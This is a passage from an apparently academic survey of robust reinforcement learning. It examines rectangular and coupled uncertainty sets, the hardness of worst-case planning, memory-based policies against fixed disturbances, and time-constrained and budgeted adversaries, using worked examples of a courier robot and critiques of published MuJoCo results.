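Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from earlier work by Goh and colleagues, uses a walker on a map of $n$ places joined by one-way streets. The walker makes no decisions and receives a reward of 1 on each visit to the starting place. The adversary chooses the probabilities of moving from each place to the next. These choices are coupled, because the probabilities of arriving at any given place from all the places on the map must add up to 1. The adversary tries to keep the walker away from the start for as long as possible, but under this constraint the average time between visits cannot exceed $n$ steps, and the return cannot fall below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. The adversary reaches this bound only if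 it can lead the walker on a tour that visits every place exactly once before returning to the start. Deciding whether a map has such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, so computing the worst-case return is also NP-hard.

The rectangular hull makes this problem easy to solve, but it changes the answer. With five places, streets between every pair, and $\gamma=0.9$, the true worst-case return is $1/(1-0.9^5)$, about 2.44. In the hull, each place may lead anywhere, regardless of where the others lead, so the adversary can send the walker back and forth forever between two places other than the start. The return is then 1, from the first visit to the start.

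Coupled sets also lack a single policy that is best from every starting point. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, two states share one parameter $p$, and the adversary does the most harm with $p=1$ in the first state and $p=0$ in the second. An agent that always starts in the second state should always take a particular action there. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, it should take that action only half the time, because the adversary can no longer choose $p$ for the second state alone. Value iteration produces one policy for all starting points, so it cannot solve such problems.

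The hardness result concerns coupled sets with many degrees of freedom, such as all the street probabilities on a large map, so designers can still consider simpler coupled sets. If one number describes the disturbance, as with the steady wind, a designer can evaluate a given policy on a grid of values and take the lowest return. M2TD3, the method from the previous section that keeps one disturbance for a whole training episode, uses a short list of candidate parameter values in a similar way. Such methods give up the guarantees of dynamic programming, but they can keep the coupling.

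### When dynamic programming gives the right answer

Grand-Clément and colleagues asked which uncertainty sets avoid this compromise. They call a set compatible with dynamic programming if the Bellman equation gives the true worst-case return over that set for every stationary policy, reward, starting distribution and discount factor.

Their answer depends on a condition they name simultaneous solvability. Give each state $s$ its own objective, a weighted sum of the transition probabilities out of that state, with weights $V_s$. The condition requires that, for every choice of weights, some single member of the set minimises all the objectives at once:

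$$\bigcap_{s}\ \arg\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \langle P_s,V_s\rangle\neq\emptyset$$

The angle brackets stand for the weighted sum. The steady wind fails this test because the leg out is worst at $w=1$ and the leg home is worst at $w=-1$.

Among closed convex sets, only rectangular ones pass. The options available at each state can be pictured as a solid shape, and a suitable choice of weights makes almost any corner of that shape the unique minimum. For one member of $\mathcal{P}$ to attain all these minima together, $\mathcal{P}$ must contain every combination of corners across states. Convexity adds everything between them, so $\mathcal{P}$ is the full product of the shapes, which is a rectangular set. Some non-convex sets pass without being rectangular, but the example that Grand-Clément and colleagues give is a technicality. It consists of the four corners of a square and its centre, and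 the centre is never the only minimum.

Therefore, no coupled, convex set exists on which dynamic programming always works. Compatibility requires the hull and the original set to give the same worst-case return for every policy and reward, but a designer is concerned with only one task. For a given task and policy, the hull still gives the right worst-case return if one member of the original set is the worst at every state.

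Suppose a robot's motor strength is unknown, and a weaker motor makes every useful move less likely to succeed. The weakest motor is then the worst one at every step, so changing the motor between steps does no extra harm, and the per-step worst case equals that of a fixed weak motor. The earlier cart of unknown mass is different if a heavy load is worse on the climb and a light one is worse on the descent. A per-step adversary can then switch the mass between the two, which makes the guaranteed return lower than any real cart could produce. A designer can check for this problem in advance by seeing whether the same parameter value is the most harmful throughout the task.

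### Sets built from shared factors

Before these limits were known, researchers had tried to build coupled sets that remain easy to solve. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, observe that in many applications the transition probabilities in different states depend on a few common causes. They assume that each distribution is a fixed mixture of $r$ factors:

$$P(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u^{\,i}_{sa}\,f_i,\qquad f_i\in\mathcal{F}_i$$

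Each factor $f_i$ is a distribution over next states. The designer knows the mixing weights $u^{\,i}_{sa}$, and the adversary picks the factors. Changing one factor affects every state-action pair in which it has nonzero weight. Goh and colleagues had used the same model for the course of patients' health. In that setting, a factor could describe one typical course of a disease, and each combination of patient and treatment could be a mixture of several factors.

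With enough factors, this form can represent any uncertainty set, including the intractable ones. Goyal and Grand-Clement therefore also assume that the adversary chooses each factor independently, which they call r-rectangularity. Under this assumption, they obtain an efficient algorithm and show that some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic. They report that in two numerical examples their policy had better worst-case and nominal returns than a policy computed from an s-rectangular set, and they conclude that factor sets are less conservative.

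Later work by Grand-Clément and colleagues casts doubt on that explanation. In the earlier paper, Goyal and Grand-Clement assume that rewards depend on the current state and action but not on the next state. Under this assumption, a factor set has the same worst-case return as its sa-rectangular hull for every stationary policy, so the agent gains nothing from the coupling. If the s-rectangular set in the numerical comparison had been the hull of the factor set, the guarantees would have been identical. The reported advantage must therefore come from a difference in which distributions the two sets allow at individual states. A factor set may describe the data better, but a rectangular set with the same options at each state would do equally well.

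The two-state example shows how much the gap between the original set and its hull depends on the reward. Both states share the same distribution over next states, so the uncertainty set is a factor set with $r=1$. When the agent earns 1 for staying where it is, the worst destination from each state is the other state. No single factor is worst for both, so the worst-case return is 4.99 on the original set but 0 on the hull. If the agent instead earns 1 for every step it spends in the first state, wherever it goes next, the second state is the worst destination from both states. The same factor is then worst for both, so the original set and the hull both give a worst-case return of 1, which the agent earns at the start.

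In an ordinary decision process, the restriction on rewards would be harmless, because a modeller can always rewrite the process so that rewards do not depend on the next state. Grand-Clément warns that this does not work for robust problems in general. When transition probabilities are uncertain, so is the expected reward of an action, and adding states to encode the reward can destroy the factor structure.

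Grand-Clément and colleagues argue that their result "undermines the practical need for non-rectangular models". That seems right for the coupled sets they study, where dynamic programming works because the coupling makes no difference. The argument does not extend to the steady wind. The reward in that example is the charge left on arrival, which depends only on the robot's state and so meets their restriction. Yet the outdoor route guarantees 2 units on the original set and 0 on the hull. The wind shifts the robot to different battery levels from different places, and no fixed mixture of independent factors can represent that. Many physical parameters act this way. For such sets, the theorem supports the criticism that per-step adversaries make policies pessimistic, since it implies that dynamic programming will misjudge at least some policies and rewards. Grand-Clément and colleagues recommend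 looking for coupled sets that can be solved efficiently by methods other than dynamic programming.

### How coupled real disturbances are

The remaining premise is that the model's errors come from quantities that don't change with the state. This holds for a payload's mass and a drone's motor constants, and errors like these make up much of the gap between simulators and real robots. It fails for pedestrians who bump into the robot, gusts between buildings, and variables missing from the state description, such as motor temperature. A set that allows independent disturbances in different states may describe these quite well, and the apparent pessimism is then a reasonable precaution. Grand-Clément and colleagues define a mixed set for sites with both kinds of error, in which the transitions share factors in some states and vary independently in the rest.

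Coupling can also arise when designers build the uncertainty set from data. They often use a confidence region that contains the true probabilities with, say, 95 per cent confidence. Grand-Clément points out that this is attractive because whenever the region does contain them, the robust policy's real return is at least as high as its computed guarantee, so the guarantee also holds with at least 95 per cent confidence. This is true for a confidence region of any shape, so other things being equal, a designer would prefer the smallest.

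The smallest region is often not rectangular, even if the errors in different states are independent. Suppose a designer estimates two probabilities from separate samples, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. The smallest region with 95 per cent coverage is a disc of radius $2.45\,\sigma$ around the estimates. The square with the same coverage extends $2.24\,\sigma$ to each side. Its area is about 6 per cent larger, and its corners lie $3.16\,\sigma$ from the centre. At one corner, both estimates are badly wrong in the harmful direction. The disc excludes this case because the two errors are improbable together, though each is plausible alone.

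The effect grows with the number of states. Suppose there are 100 such estimates and the return falls in proportion to the sum of their errors. The worst sum in the 95 per cent ball is about $112\,\sigma$. In the 95 per cent cube it is about $347\,\sigma$, because the cube allows every estimate to be wrong in the harmful direction at once. If a designer specifies the ball but computes with a per-step adversary, the worst sum rises to about $1{,}115\,\sigma$. The adversary can use the whole allowance for error at every state, which amounts to taking the hull of the ball. If the computation requires a rectangular set, it is much better to calibrate a cube from the start than to specify a ball and let the algorithm replace it with its hull.

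But the smallest region does not always give the best guarantee. If the return depends on just one of the 100 probabilities, the ball allows that estimate to be wrong by $11.2\,\sigma$, because it limits only the combined error, which can all fall on one estimate. The cube, which is rectangular, allows only $3.5\,\sigma$ and is therefore less pessimistic. Non-rectangular regions are less pessimistic when the return depends on many estimates at once, as it usually does in a long task that passes through many states.

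## What an agent gains when the disturbance stays fixed

If a disturbance lasts for a whole episode, an agent with memory can identify it and adapt. The guarantees compared so far mostly do not account for this. Lemma 3.3 shows that fixed and changing disturbances do equal harm on a rectangular set, but it covers only stationary policies. Iyengar wrote that the effects of assuming rectangularity are "not serious" for an agent restricted to such policies. An agent that uses its history may lose much more under a per-step adversary than under a fixed disturbance, because the adversary can make past observations uninformative.

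### One trip reveals the wind

Suppose the courier robot's wind stays the same all day, with either the left side always sheltered ($p=1$) or the right side always sheltered ($p=0$). Without memory, the robot can do no better than flip a coin before every trip, which guarantees 2.37.

Grand-Clément compares this with a policy that flips the coin only once. If the first trip succeeds, the robot takes the same side forever, and if it fails, the robot switches sides forever. The first trip succeeds half the time and every later trip succeeds, so the return is

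$$\gamma\left(\frac12+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\right)\approx 4.29$$

for $\gamma=0.9$. A robot that knew the wind in advance would get 4.74, so not knowing it costs only the 0.45 that the robot loses on average by guessing on the first trip. No policy can guarantee more than 4.29. If the two winds were equally likely, any first choice would fail half the time, and a policy's worst return cannot exceed its average.

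The same policy does badly if the adversary can reset $p$ before each trip. After the first trip the robot's next move is predictable, so the adversary shelters the other side every time and the robot collects only the 0.45 it expects from the first trip. The coin flip still gets 2.37, and Grand-Clément shows that no policy, with or without memory, can guarantee more against this adversary. The adversary could also pick $p$ by coin flip before each trip, and then past trips would give the robot no information about the next one.

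| Policy | $p$ is 0 or 1, fixed all day | $p$ is anything from 0 to 1, fixed all day | $p$ is 0 or 1, reset before each trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip before every trip | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| One coin flip, then repeat or switch | 4.29 | 2.37 | 0.45 |

### When memory does not raise the guarantee

In the middle column of the table, the wind is fixed, but memory does not improve the guarantee because the range now includes $p=1/2$, where every policy gets 2.37, even one that knows $p$.

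The same is true of any closed, convex s-rectangular set, since the robust Bellman equation already gives the best guarantee there. The courier's two-wind set is s-rectangular, but it is not convex because it leaves out the values between 0 and 1. On sa-rectangular sets, memory never raises the guarantee, even if the set is not convex. Memory therefore improves the worst-case guarantee against a fixed disturbance only if the uncertainty set has gaps, as the courier's does, or couples different states.

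The guarantee hides a large difference between the two policies, though. For a fixed $p$, the robot that flips once settles on the left side with probability $p$ and on the right with probability $1-p$. Each later trip then succeeds with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2,$$

which is 1/2 at $p=1/2$ and higher everywhere else. At $p=0.9$ this policy returns 3.60 and the coin flip 2.37. It is never worse than the coin flip under any fixed wind, yet the worst-case objective scores them equally.

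If the set is coupled, memory can raise the guarantee even when the set is convex and includes $p=1/2$. Suppose each side of the building has two exposed corners, and the robot is lost only if a gust hits it at both. Gusts hit independently, with probability $1-p$ at each left corner and $p$ at each right corner. The left side then succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^2$ and the right side with probability $1-p^2$. At $p=1/2$ both succeed three times out of four. The coin flip now does worst at $p=0$ and $p=1$, where it succeeds half the time, and no other memoryless policy can guarantee more. But at those values a single trip shows which side is safe. A robot that flips a coin for the first trip, then stays with that side if it succeeded and switches if it failed, succeeds on each later trip with probability $1-p(1-p)$, which is at least 3/4 for every $p$.

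The mechanism in the all-or-nothing wind example is likely to be common in robotics. A single parameter, such as mass or friction, usually affects many points in a task, so an extreme value can be both very harmful and easy to recognise.

### The price of using history

The best policy against a fixed disturbance may depend on the full history. Grand-Clément notes that finding it is NP-hard in general, even when the uncertainty set contains only two environments. Evaluating a given stationary policy in two environments is easy, so the difficulty is in finding the best policy.

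Discounting limits how long the agent has to remember. Grand-Clément proves that a policy can come arbitrarily close to the optimum even if it eventually stops using its history. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, all rewards after step 44 are worth less than 0.1 in total, so an agent could ignore its record from then on. But 44 steps are 22 trips for the courier, and with two sides and two outcomes per trip there are $4^{22}$ possible records, about 18 trillion. The courier needs to keep only a few counts, because the order of its trips carries no information. In a task where the order matters, there may be no such short summary.

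The agent's problem resembles a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent cannot see part of the state. Here the hidden part is the disturbance, which never changes. The standard approach is to keep a running estimate of the probability of each hidden state, which requires starting probabilities. Domain randomization provides these through the distribution it draws disturbances from, but the worst-case problem does not.

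Average-case training can therefore reward memory where worst-case training does not. If the courier's simulator draws $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each episode, every memoryless policy succeeds on half its trips on average. The robot that flips once succeeds on two thirds of its trips after the first. A robot that knew $p$ would succeed on three quarters, and one that kept counting successes on both sides could get close to that rate over a long day. A memoryless network cannot make these gains because it must use one compromise policy for the whole range of $p$.

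### Learning over the long run

Under discounting, a mistake on the first trip lowers the total reward more than the same mistake later. A system that runs indefinitely, such as a warehouse or a power grid, may be better judged by its average reward per step over an unlimited period, which a few early mistakes don't affect. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) contains a version of the two-action example in which the reward is 1 in the good state, -1 in the bad state and 0 in the starting state. The best stationary policy guarantees an average of 0. An agent that observes where its first move leads and then always picks the right action is guaranteed an average of 0.5. No policy could do better, because the agent spends every other step in the starting state.

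Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, extend this idea to coupled sets in general. In their model the adversary commits to one environment for good and the agent may use its whole history. They measure an agent's learning by its regret, the reward it has lost after $T$ steps compared with the best average available in the environment it actually faces:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[\alpha_P-r_t\bigr]$$

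Here $\alpha_P$ is the highest average reward any policy can achieve in environment $P$. If a policy's regret grows more slowly than $T$ in every environment in the set, its regret per step goes to zero. Wang and Si prove that any policy with this property also has the best possible worst-case average reward, and that this value is the smallest $\alpha_P$ in the set.

No policy can average more than $\alpha_P$ in environment $P$, so no guarantee can exceed the smallest $\alpha_P$. A policy whose regret per step goes to zero reaches $\alpha_P in each environment, so its guarantee equals the smallest $\alpha_P$. This proof does not use rectangularity or a Bellman equation for the adversary. A general-purpose learning algorithm that ignores the uncertainty set can therefore be optimally robust by this measure, even where planning against the same set is intractable.

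The result requires that the agent can recover from its early mistakes. Wang and Si give an example in which the agent makes one choice and then earns either 1 forever or 0 forever, and the good action differs between the two possible environments. The best average in each environment is 1, but no policy can guarantee more than 1/2, because the agent cannot choose again once it learns which action is good. The guess on the first cell of the windy bridge had the same effect. Wang and Si exclude such cases by assuming weak communication, which means that, in each environment, the agent can get from any state to any other, except for some states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. They show that suitable learning policies exist under this assumption.

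### Losses during learning

A policy with an optimal average reward can still collect poor rewards along the way. Wang and Si give an example with one state and two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. A policy can keep returning to the worthless action in ever rarer stretches, so that its average reward still tends to 1 while its total loss grows without limit. Less contrived learners have a milder form of this problem because they never fully stop exploring. Their total loss, or regret, typically grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. If a run is a hundred times longer, the total loss is then about ten times larger, although the loss per step falls to a tenth.

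Wang and Si propose a policy whose cumulative shortfall stays bounded. It works in stages of increasing length. At the start of each stage, the agent assumes it is in the worst environment in the set and follows the best stationary policy for that environment. It also runs a statistical test on the transitions it observes. If they become too improbable under the assumed environment, the agent switches to a general learning algorithm for the rest of the stage. Later stages use stricter tests, so false alarms become rarer.

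The test compares how well the assumed environment and a weighted mixture of alternatives explain the data. It rejects the assumption when the mixture's likelihood reaches $1/\rho$ times that of the assumed environment, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm in that run of the test below $\rho$. For a simpler test with a single alternative, suppose the courier assumes $p=0.5$, tests it against $p=0.9$ and keeps going left. Each success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.8 and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. If $p$ really is 0.9, the ratio reaches 100 after about 13 trips on average. Reducing the false-alarm probability from one in a hundred to one in a thousand adds only about six trips. Wang and Si prove that the delay of their own test also grows logarithmically in $1/\rho$.

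The bound holds because Wang and Si measure the shortfall against the smallest $\alpha_P$ in the set rather than the best average in the environment the agent faces. In the worst environment, the agent rarely abandons the right policy. In a better one, even a clumsy learner eventually collects more reward than the worst-case average, and the surplus offsets what it loses by exploring. The agent may still earn much less than one that knew the real environment. For a robot that breaks when it explores, a bound on the total shortfall may also be too weak, since it doesn't limit the damage in any single trial.

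### Searching for one bad environment at a time

An algorithm that plans against fixed disturbances but does not try to identify them avoids these learning losses. Zouitine and colleagues propose one called IWOCS, short for Incremental Worst-Case Search. It replaces the contest between agent and adversary with a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems:

1. Pick one environment $P_0$ from the uncertainty set and find the best policy for it, together with $Q^*_{P_0}(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.
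2. Build a candidate policy. With environments $P_0,\ldots,P_i$ solved so far, score each action by its lowest value among them, $Q_i(s,a)=\min_{j\le i}Q^*_{P_j}(s,a)$, and take the action with the highest score.
3. Search the whole uncertainty set for the environment in which this candidate has its lowest return.
4. If that return matches the score $Q_i$ predicted at the start, stop. Otherwise solve the new environment, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

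The scores can only fall as the list grows, so they converge, but Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may not be the true robust value. In the courier example, suppose the search starts with $p=0.9$, where the best policy is to always go left. The worst environment for that policy is $p=0.3$, where the best policy is to always go right. The lower of the two $Q^*$ values is 2.96 for left and 3.32 for right, so the new candidate always goes right. Its worst environment is $p=0.9$, which is already on the list. The search is stuck with a policy that guarantees 0.47, although always going left guarantees 1.42 and the coin flip 2.37. The predicted 3.32 was far too high because each $Q^*$ is calculated as if the robot will act optimally in that environment from then on, which requires knowing which environment it is in.

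The reasoning behind IWOCS assumes an sa-rectangular set, which the courier's set is not. Zouitine and colleagues first test the method on a grid world where breaking this assumption causes no trouble. An agent walks to a goal through one of three corridors, with a reward of −1 per step, and wind knocks it back with probability $\alpha$ in the top corridor, $\alpha^3$ in the middle one and $\alpha^6$ in the bottom one. The parameter $\alpha$ takes 25 values from 0 to 0.5. IWOCS finds the worst $\alpha$ after two iterations and reaches the same value as robust value iteration. But the largest $\alpha$ is the worst in every corridor, so the adversary never has to trade off harm in one corridor against harm in another, which is the conflict that makes coupled sets hard.

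The harder test uses eleven tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with walkers, hoppers and similar machines. The uncertainty set covers mass and friction, plus a third parameter in some tasks. Zouitine and colleagues solve each environment with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, and look for bad environments by grid or evolutionary search. They scale the results so that 0 is the worst-case score of an agent trained only in the default environment and 1 is M2TD3's worst-case score. Averaged over the tasks, IWOCS scores 2.04 with grid search and 1.88 with evolutionary search. Domain randomization scores 0.70, and training against Pinto's per-step adversary scores about 0.

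The average of 2.04 means that the improvement over the default agent is roughly twice M2TD3's, not that the return is twice as high. The average is that high largely because of two hopper tasks, with scores of 6.52 and 4.94; the median is 1.18. On the two tasks with a four-legged "ant", grid-search IWOCS scores below 0.3, and Zouitine and colleagues attribute this to a parameter range that includes almost zero mass and friction. Some of the advantage could also come from SAC. They cite evidence that SAC produces locally robust policies on its own, but the default and domain-randomized agents use a different algorithm, and the results don't include an agent trained with SAC alone.

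Getting stuck also happens in practice. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, Zouitine and colleagues list the worst-case return at each iteration for ten runs. Six runs improve it from 56,700 to between 68,800 and 74,600. The other four stop after one iteration at 56,700, because the search returns the environment they have just trained on.

Zouitine and colleagues restrict their analysis to stationary policies, so in theory IWOCS gives up everything an agent could gain by identifying a fixed disturbance. The neural-network version recovers some of this ability. For each solved environment, it also trains a model to predict the next state, and it ignores that environment's values whenever the model mispredicted the result of the agent's last action. If no environment passes this check, the agent falls back on a policy trained with domain randomization. The check is meant to avoid relying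 on networks in unfamiliar states, but a bad prediction can also mean that the robot is heavier or the floor more slippery than in that environment. The controller therefore has one step of memory and a crude way to tell environments apart. This may help explain why IWOCS, which targets the worst case, also has the best average return across the parameter grid, 3.13 on a similar scale against 1.21 for domain randomization. Zouitine and colleagues credit the fallback policy and the use of several specialised policies instead of one compromise, both of which depend on this check.

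## Adversaries limited in how fast or how often they may change

Few real disturbances stay exactly fixed for an episode or change freely at every step. A pendulum's rod stretches slowly with wear, and traffic builds up over an hour. Storms and equipment failures are sudden but rare. Researchers have modelled slow changes by limiting how much a disturbance may change per step, and rare ones by limiting how many times a disturbance may occur. An adversary under either limit can still respond to the agent during the episode, but it can produce fewer of the combinations of disturbances that make the per-step worst case too pessimistic.

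### A limit on speed

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, describe the disturbance by a list of physical parameters $\psi$, such as a pendulum's mass and rod length. (The team includes all three developers of IWOCS.) The adversary may shift this list by at most $L$ at each step:

$$\|\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\|\le L$$

On the courier's round trip, the outdoor route leaves $2-w_1+w_2$ units of charge, where $w_1$ is the west wind on the way out and $w_2$ is the west wind on the way back. If the wind can change by at most $L$ between the two legs, the adversary can reduce this to $2-L$. The outdoor route therefore guarantees 2 units against a steady wind ($L=0$) and 0 against a per-step adversary ($L=2$). The covered passage always leaves 1 unit, so the robot should go outdoors if $L$ is below 1 and take the passage if $L$ is above 1.

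A small per-step limit can still allow large changes over an episode. Suppose each leg takes 500 steps and the wind can change by 0.002 per step, a thousandth of its range. An adversary that starts with the strongest west wind and shifts steadily to the strongest east wind gives the robot an average headwind of 0.5 on each leg. The robot gets home with 1 unit, so this slow adversary does half the damage of an unrestricted one.

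The adversary's options now depend on where it left the parameters at the previous step, which the ordinary robust Bellman equation ignores. Zouitine and colleagues solve this by adding $\psi$ to the state:

$$v(s,\psi)=\max_{\pi_s}\ \min_{\|b\|\le L}\ \sum_a\pi_s(a)\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_{\psi+b}(s,a,s')\,v(s',\psi+b)\Bigr]$$

Here $b$ is the adversary's shift, and $P_{\psi+b}$ gives the transition probabilities under the shifted parameters. The next state's value also uses the shifted parameters, because the adversary must continue from wherever it has moved. Zouitine and colleagues prove that repeated passes converge to a unique solution even if the original set is coupled. The enlarged problem is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice at one pair $(s,\psi)$ does not restrict its options at another. Grand-Clément and colleagues showed that dynamic programming generally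 needs this property.

At $L=0$ the equation separates into one ordinary decision problem for each $\psi$. An agent that can see $\psi$ then needs no robustness and can follow the best policy for its environment. A fixed disturbance that the agent cannot see is harder to handle. Once $L$ is large enough for the adversary to jump between any two members of the set, the previous $\psi$ no longer restricts its choice at any step. Knowing the previous $\psi$ doesn't help the agent either, because the adversary moves after the agent has acted. With a small $L$, the $\psi$ that the agent last saw differs from the current one by at most $L$.

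Zouitine and colleagues test three versions of the agent. Oracle-TC receives the state and the current $\psi$, so the equation applies to it. Stacked-TC receives the current state and the previous state and action, from which it may roughly infer $\psi$. Vanilla TC receives only the current state. For the last two, an optimal stationary policy may not exist, and the value estimates may not converge. Zouitine and colleagues prove that the worst-case return cannot change abruptly over time, but their bound is loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the return cannot exceed 100. If the transition probabilities out of each state shift by a total of 0.001 per step, the bound allows the return to change by 9.9 per step, so after about ten steps it allows any possible change.

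### Results on simulated robots

The experiments use five MuJoCo tasks: an ant, a half-cheetah, a hopper, a walker and a humanoid that has to stand up. Three parameters vary in each task, such as ground friction and the masses of the torso and thigh for the hopper, or the masses of the torso and two legs for the ant. Zouitine and colleagues scale each parameter from 0 to 1 and train with $L=0.001$, so the adversary can just about move one parameter across its range in a 1,000-step episode.

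The experiments add the speed limit to two existing methods, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) and M2TD3. RARL's adversary here sets the physical parameters at every step instead of pushing the robot. The comparison also includes domain randomization and TD3, a standard learning algorithm trained here only in the default environment. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

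For the first test, Zouitine and colleagues train a new adversary against each finished agent, with the same limit of 0.001. For the second, they hold the parameters fixed at each of 1,000 grid points and record the lowest and average returns. Scores use the same scale as for IWOCS, with TD3 at 0 and M2TD3 at 1 on each test.

| Training method | Slow adversary | Worst fixed setting | Average fixed setting |
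|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, default environment only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Vanilla TC with RARL | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| Vanilla TC with M2TD3 | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Stacked-TC with RARL | 1.78 | 0.92 | 1.81 |
| Stacked-TC with M2TD3 | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Oracle-TC with RARL | 2.54 | 0.86 | 2.66 |
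| Oracle-TC with M2TD3 | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |

Comparing RARL with vanilla TC with RARL is the cleanest test of the speed limit, since the two differ mainly in how far the adversary may move per step. The limit raises all three scores. On the half-cheetah, it raises the average return over the fixed settings from 207 to 6,093, compared with 2,351 for TD3. This fits the view that per-step adversaries make policies too cautious, but RARL's agents may instead have learned little under such strong disturbances. Separating the two explanations would require testing the agents against the unrestricted adversary they trained with, and Zouitine and colleagues report no such test.

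Domain randomization, which has no adversary, does about as well as vanilla TC with RARL on two of the three tests. It scores lower at the worst fixed setting, 0.52 against 0.92, but the spread across training runs is more than 1 for both methods.

Vanilla TC's better scores than M2TD3 are not evidence that restricting the adversary helped. M2TD3 already keeps the parameters fixed during each training episode, so vanilla TC trains against a freer adversary than M2TD3 does. Vanilla TC also replaces M2TD3's list of candidate parameter values with a neural network that responds to the state and action.

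The first and last columns of the table are nearly identical, which suggests that the slow adversary measures something close to average performance. On the ant, vanilla TC with M2TD3 gets a return of 7,181 against the slow adversary and 7,367 on average over the fixed settings, but −271 at the worst one. If the slow adversary could choose where to start, it could hold the return to −271 by starting at the worst setting and staying there. The most likely explanation is that the starting parameters were random, as in the paper's tests with scripted changes. An adversary that starts at an ordinary setting and needs up to a whole episode to reach a bad one can do little harm on the way. Zouitine and colleagues checked that each adversary's training had levelled off, but that does not address the starting point.

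The headline improvement, up to 2.9 times M2TD3's, is thus mostly in average return. At the worst fixed setting, the same agent scores 1.02, no better than M2TD3. On the ant, its score at the worst setting is −271, far below M2TD3's 2,323 and level with that of an agent that had no robust training.

Zouitine and colleagues also write that the time-constrained agents beat all the others in every environment. But on the ant, domain randomization scores 1.58 against the slow adversary, while the best time-constrained agent that cannot see $\psi$ scores 1.57. The humanoid scores in this test are doubtful as well. M2TD3's return is 102,839, below TD3's 104,877, so the stated formula would give M2TD3 a score of −1 instead of 1. Without the humanoid, the M2TD3-based agents rank as the theory predicts. The one that sees $\psi$ scores 3.41, the one that sees the last transition scores 2.98, and the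 one that sees only the current state scores 2.62.

In further tests, the parameters follow scripts that ignore the agent. One script is a random walk with steps of up to 0.1, a hundred times the limit used in training, and the others follow cosine, linear, logarithmic or exponential curves. The best vanilla or stacked agent beats every method without the speed limit in all five tasks under the cosine, logarithmic and exponential scripts, and in four of the five under the random walk and linear scripts. On the hopper under the random walk, vanilla TC with M2TD3 scores 2,157. Oddly, TD3, which has no robust training, scores 1,944 there, more than domain randomization (1,416), M2TD3 (1,018) and RARL (390).

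### Whether the limit excludes robust policies

Zouitine and colleagues argue that the time-constrained problem always has a solution that also solves the unrestricted one. By Iyengar's Lemma 3.3, the worst adversary for a stationary policy on a rectangular set can itself be stationary. They reason that a stationary adversary satisfies any limit on change over time.

The argument uses "stationary" in two senses. In Iyengar's lemma, a stationary adversary may assign different parameters to each state, so the parameters can change by any amount as the agent moves. Only an adversary that uses the same parameters in every state is guaranteed to respect the limit on how fast they may change, and the lemma does not imply that such an adversary is the worst.

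The round trip is a counterexample. If each street can have its own permanent wind, the set is rectangular and the worst adversary is stationary. But the wind the robot meets then changes by 2 between the legs, which is not allowed under any limit below 2. With $L=0.5$, the outdoor route guarantees 1.5 units and is the only optimal choice, whereas only the passage is optimal against the unrestricted adversary.

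The claim holds if one parameter value is the worst in every state and the adversary can start there, as with the weak motor. But the speed limit does not reduce pessimism in that case. In other cases, any reduction in pessimism comes from giving up protection against fast changes.

Zouitine and colleagues cite the random-walk test as practical confirmation and describe it as a setting without the time constraint. But the walk is limited to 0.1 per step, and it moves at random instead of targeting the agent's weaknesses.

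### Drifting attacks on observations and actions

Attacks on what the agent sees or does can also be linked over time. Liang, Sun and colleagues introduced such attacks in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023), arguing that practical disturbances are usually linked from one moment to the next, whereas earlier robust methods mostly studied independent noise. They treat the problem as a two-player game in which part of the situation is hidden. Their method, GRAD, looks for an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain much by switching. According to Zouitine and colleagues, GRAD trains the agent against a population of adversaries and keeps disturbances close to a nominal model, while their own method lets the parameters range over a wider set.

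Liang and colleagues report that on continuous-control tasks GRAD is more robust than earlier methods, whether or not the attacks are linked over time. This is compatible with the courier example, where no single route is optimal against both slow and fast winds, because a well-trained policy can beat earlier ones against both kinds of attack without having the best possible guarantee against either.

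### A budget of deviations

Limiting how fast the environment may change suits gradual changes such as wear and traffic, but it rules out sudden ones such as storms, even if they are rare. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) instead limits the number of deviations. Each state has nominal transition probabilities and rewards, plus a set of alternatives, and the adversary may use the alternatives at most $D$ times. The agent faces the nominal environment when $D=0$, and the uncertainty set is rectangular when $D$ is large enough for the adversary to deviate at every opportunity.

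A probability bound justifies the budget. If deviations happen independently, their number is unlikely to be much above its average. For 100 steps with a 5 per cent chance of deviation at each, the bound gives at most 11 deviations with 95 per cent confidence. For 1,000 steps it gives 68, a smaller share of the steps, so the budget's advantage over a rectangular set grows with the length of the task. The bound does not cover deviations that cluster, such as storms that come in quick succession, because these are not independent.

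In the non-adaptive version, the adversary picks the deviating states before the episode, and the agent never learns which they are. In the adaptive version, the adversary chooses during the episode, and the agent sees each deviation after it happens. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two states, each worth 1 normally and 0 if it deviates, and $D=1$. The non-adaptive adversary must pick one state in advance, so the action is worth 1/2. The adaptive adversary can wait and make whichever state the agent reaches deviate, so the action is worth 0.

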